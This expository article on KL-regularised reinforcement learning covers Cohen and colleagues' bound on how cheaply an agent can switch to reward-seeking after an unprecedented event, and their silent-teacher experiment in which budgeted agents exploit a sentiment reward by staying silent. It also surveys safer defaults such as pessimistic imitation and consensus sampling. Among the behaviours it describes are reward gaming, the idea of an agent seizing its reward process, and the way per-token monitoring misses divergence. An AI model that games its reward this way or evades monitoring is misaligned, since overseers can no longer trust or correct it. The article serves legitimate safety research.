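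Suppose an email assistant receives its first message from a regulator. One model predicts that people will keep deleting 1% of threads, as usual. Another predicts that they will delete every thread from then on. The second model is absurd, but its predictions have been exactly as accurate as the first's so far, because the two differ only after a regulator writes. If the extra rule takes ten bits to encode, and the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the second model has about a thousandth of the total weight.

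An agent that now deletes every thread diverges from the imitation as follows.

| Deletion | Probability under the imitation | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| Second | 10% | 2.30 |
| Third | 91% | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Each deletion is evidence for the absurd model, so after three of them the imitation gives nearly all its probability to further deletions. The agent's total KL divergence from the imitation never exceeds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many threads it deletes. If people would have carried on as usual, the agent's divergence from their behaviour after 1,000 deletions would be about 4,600 nats.

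Cohen and colleagues' first theorem generalises this example. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program. Let E be any event that has not happened before. For every model there is a longer one that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward. The extra length is at most

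Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the function that scores the agent's behaviour, v is a score that the new behaviour must exceed, and ξ is the imitator's probability of the history so far. The small constant d covers the code for searching through possible policies.

The longer and shorter models have made the same predictions, so the record doesn't change their relative weights. Together the longer models have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and therefore

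KL(reward-seeking policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2

in nats. (The paper divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser bound when the logarithm is natural.) The target v can be anything below the highest achievable score, so a policy with nearly the maximum reward is available at this cost. The bound is the same however safely the imitated people behave.

It also doesn't grow with the number of steps after the event. If the switch took 1,000 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 693 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over ten million actions. An agent with a fixed KL budget can follow the default until the event occurs and use the budget then.

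This is a problem only if getting nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because an agent acting in the real world might get the most reward by taking control of the process that supplies it. If the reward were perfect, the theorem would merely show that the limit allows very good behaviour.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance measures how much probability must move to turn one policy into another. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the best policy increases the probability of only the highest-value actions, even when the default is a perfect copy of people. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could spend 10% of its time taking an action that people never take. A finite limit on KL divergence from people's own policy would forbid this.

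### Why more data helps so little

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. With more data, more kinds of event have already happened, so an event must be more complicated to be new. This increases K(E), and with it the KL limit that a developer could safely allow, but only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

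The proof uses events of the form "this is step T". Some very large values of T, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, and reaching one is always unprecedented.

But the proof doesn't establish how soon the event will occur. It could first happen at step 10^100, far beyond any system's working life. The paper's practical example is more persuasive. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets, but their cars still encounter road conditions that nobody has recorded.

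### The silent teacher

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's side and also served as the default policy for the teacher. A sentiment classifier rated how positive each student reply was from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

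The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers built this limit into the network after failing to find a suitable penalty per token. A weak penalty had little effect once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a strong one stopped it from learning.

The agents learned to leave their turns empty. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agent used much of its KL budget to establish the pattern in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added very little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. The 10-nat agent used almost all its budget on the same strategy, with moderate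 success.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the policy named first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Default against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Default against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always produce a kind of conversation that the default produces once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. They seem likely to be right, but they didn't measure how often real teachers do this.

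They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the divergence allowed per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Switching to silence uses as much of the divergence budget in a long conversation as in a short one, and more of the long conversation comes after the switch. A developer who monitored only the divergence per token would wrongly conclude that the agents had moved closer to the default.

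Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. It shows an agent steering an imitation into a simple pattern for a small one-off penalty. The theorem also requires high-reward behaviour to be generally simple, and the experiment doesn't show this, because silence would be simple whatever the reward. Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that a failure there is a warning about systems that come closer to that ideal.

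### How much of this affects the approval posterior

The posterior policy can make an action at most 1/Z times as likely as the imitation does, but this doesn't limit how much more often it takes the action than people would. If people delete one thread in a million and the imitation deletes one in 100, a posterior with Z = 0.77 could delete up to 1.3% of threads, or 13,000 times as many as people would.

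The posterior is much less vulnerable to the one-off switch. In the regulator example, suppose the overseer judges each run of the assistant once, at the end, and approves of 45% of ordinary runs. Suppose also that the approval model wrongly assigns an approval probability of 1 to runs in which the assistant deletes everything. Such runs occur about 0.1% of the time under the imitation and 0.22% under the posterior. A KL limit of 7 nats would allow the assistant to delete everything in every run. The posterior's protection disappears at low temperatures, and at β = 0.1 the assistant would delete everything in 75% of runs.

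The approval model may also be least reliable in these situations, since overseers have never judged anything like them. The default policy and the approval model can therefore both be wrong in the same situation.

Unlike KL limits, limits on probability ratios can be chained. If the imitation is at most c times as likely as people are to take any given action, the posterior is at most c/Z times as likely as people are to take it. However, ordinary imitation learning doesn't keep c small, and c is infinite if the imitation ever does something that people never do.

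### A pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator for which c is 1 with high probability. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Minimum |
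|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Ask a question | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Send at once | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Delete the thread | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Let a person choose | | | | 0.08 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the three models equal weight would delete 0.67% of threads. The pessimistic imitator never deletes one by itself, because Model A gives deletion zero probability. When the regulator writes, the two models in the earlier example assign probabilities that barely overlap, so a pessimistic imitator that included both would let a person choose 99% of the time.

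The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this imitator as the default policy. Write ν for its probabilities and μ for the people's. As long as the true model is in the set, ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action, so ln(π/ν) is at least as large as ln(π/μ). Averaging over the agent's actions gives

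KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the people it imitates. A policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can't take an action that those people would never take. The authors describe the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The same default would also help the approval rule. One could treat handing the decision to a person as an extra action that the overseer always approves. With the earlier approval probabilities for the other actions, Z is then 0.789, so the posterior can make each of them at most 1.27 times as likely as people do.

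The price is that people have to remain available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over all time, so asking becomes rare. Their upper limit on this sum is

number of actions × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

where w is the true model's prior weight. In a toy example, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models and α = 10^(−14). If the models had equal prior weights, the limit would be about 10^50, which is useless in practice. But the imitator asked for help only about 487 times in 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

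The guarantees require the true model to be among those the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is infeasible in many settings. Choosing α also requires an estimate of that model's prior weight. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

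Some readers object to the aim itself. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argues that reward may extend to new situations better than behaviour does, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken some of the steps that led to it. The authors acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit an AI's potential, but they expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level.

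### Imitations that are too certain

Real neural networks can have the opposite fault to the open-minded Bayesian imitator. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks. For each situation, the network gave a normal distribution over actions. The variance fell almost to zero in unfamiliar situations, where it should have been large because the network had no evidence about what an expert would do.

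The KL penalty then forces the new policy to copy a baseless guess. For normal distributions, the penalty contains the term

(μ − μ0)² / (2σ0²)

where μ and μ0 are the average actions of the new policy and the default, and σ0² is the default's variance. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradients grow in the same way and can make training unstable. When the researchers kept the default's average actions fixed and reduced only its variance, learning slowed or failed.

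Neither setting a minimum variance nor combining several networks solved the problem. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door. Every version of the default policy used the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained using variances from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained using the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time. On another task with 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process made each round of training take almost four times as long.

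*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a default that spreads its probability more widely where demonstrations are scarce. If people take a useful action 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten demonstrations won't include it. An imitation that copies the observed frequencies then gives the action zero probability, and further training on the imitation's own attempts may never produce it. After the same ten demonstrations, a Bayesian imitator with a uniform prior over four actions would give the unseen action a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained robot policies to approximate this kind of posterior. These policies performed no worse than ordinary imitations before reinforcement learning, which then improved them more efficiently.

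However, the same arithmetic gives 7% to every unseen action, including deleting a thread. Wagenmaker and colleagues want the imitation's probabilities not to fall too far below the people's, whereas the pessimistic imitator's probabilities must not exceed the people's. A wide default makes sense when the reward is reliable and failed attempts do little harm, as in a simulator. When the reward may be wrong and mistakes are permanent, Cohen and colleagues' argument is a reason to ask for help instead.

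### Practical approximations

Consensus sampling is a tractable relative of the pessimistic imitator. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models, some of which may be unsafe. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and computes the reply's probability under every model. It accepts the reply with probability

average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities

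and otherwise tries again. After R failed attempts, it declines to answer.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm outputs each reply with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and declines with the remaining probability. In the table of three models, it would decline 8% of the time. With R = 2 it would decline only 0.6% of the time, but it could output a reply with up to twice that lowest probability. If one of the models accurately represents the trusted people, no reply is more than R times as likely as it would be from them.

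When s = 1, a single bad model can make the algorithm decline every time, so the developer may prefer a larger s. The risk of an unsafe reply is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Differences in phrasing are a harder problem. Even good models may phrase things differently, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between them can shrink exponentially with the length of the reply. A pessimistic imitator that works token by token has a similar difficulty. If its models overlap by 98% at every token, it finishes a 200-token reply without asking for help only 1.8% of the time. Short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions, are more promising.

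A softer way to combine models is to penalise divergence from all of them. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that the exact solution replaces the default with a weighted geometric mean of the reference models. If two equally weighted models give deletion probabilities of 1% and 0.0001%, their geometric mean is 0.01% before rescaling. An action still gets zero probability if any one model gives it zero, but otherwise its combined probability can exceed the people's own probability of taking it.

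Another approach is to stop when the models disagree. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an imitator that learned in one environment and must act in another. The imitator has recordings of an expert's actions in the first environment, but from the second it has only the situations the expert passed through. One policy consistent with the recordings controls the system, and a small set of other consistent policies acts as validators. The system stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

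A few validators are enough because, by symmetry, if 19 validators and a challenger are drawn in the same way, the challenger has at most a one-in-20 chance of being the first to disagree, however long the task is. Goel and colleagues use this to choose validators that will usually stop the system before it departs from the expert. Their guarantees weaken gradually if no available policy matches the expert exactly, which relaxes one of the pessimistic imitator's main requirements. But the method needs examples of the expert in the new environment, so it can't prepare a system for something nobody has encountered.

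When a capable person is available, the agent can ask for help instead of stopping. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that never observes rewards and learns only from a mentor's answers. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent without a mentor, which can either follow a default policy or do nothing. The default works well on familiar inputs and unpredictably on others, so the agent experiments only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. This approach works only if doing nothing is safe, as it usually is when an assistant leaves an email unanswered for a while.
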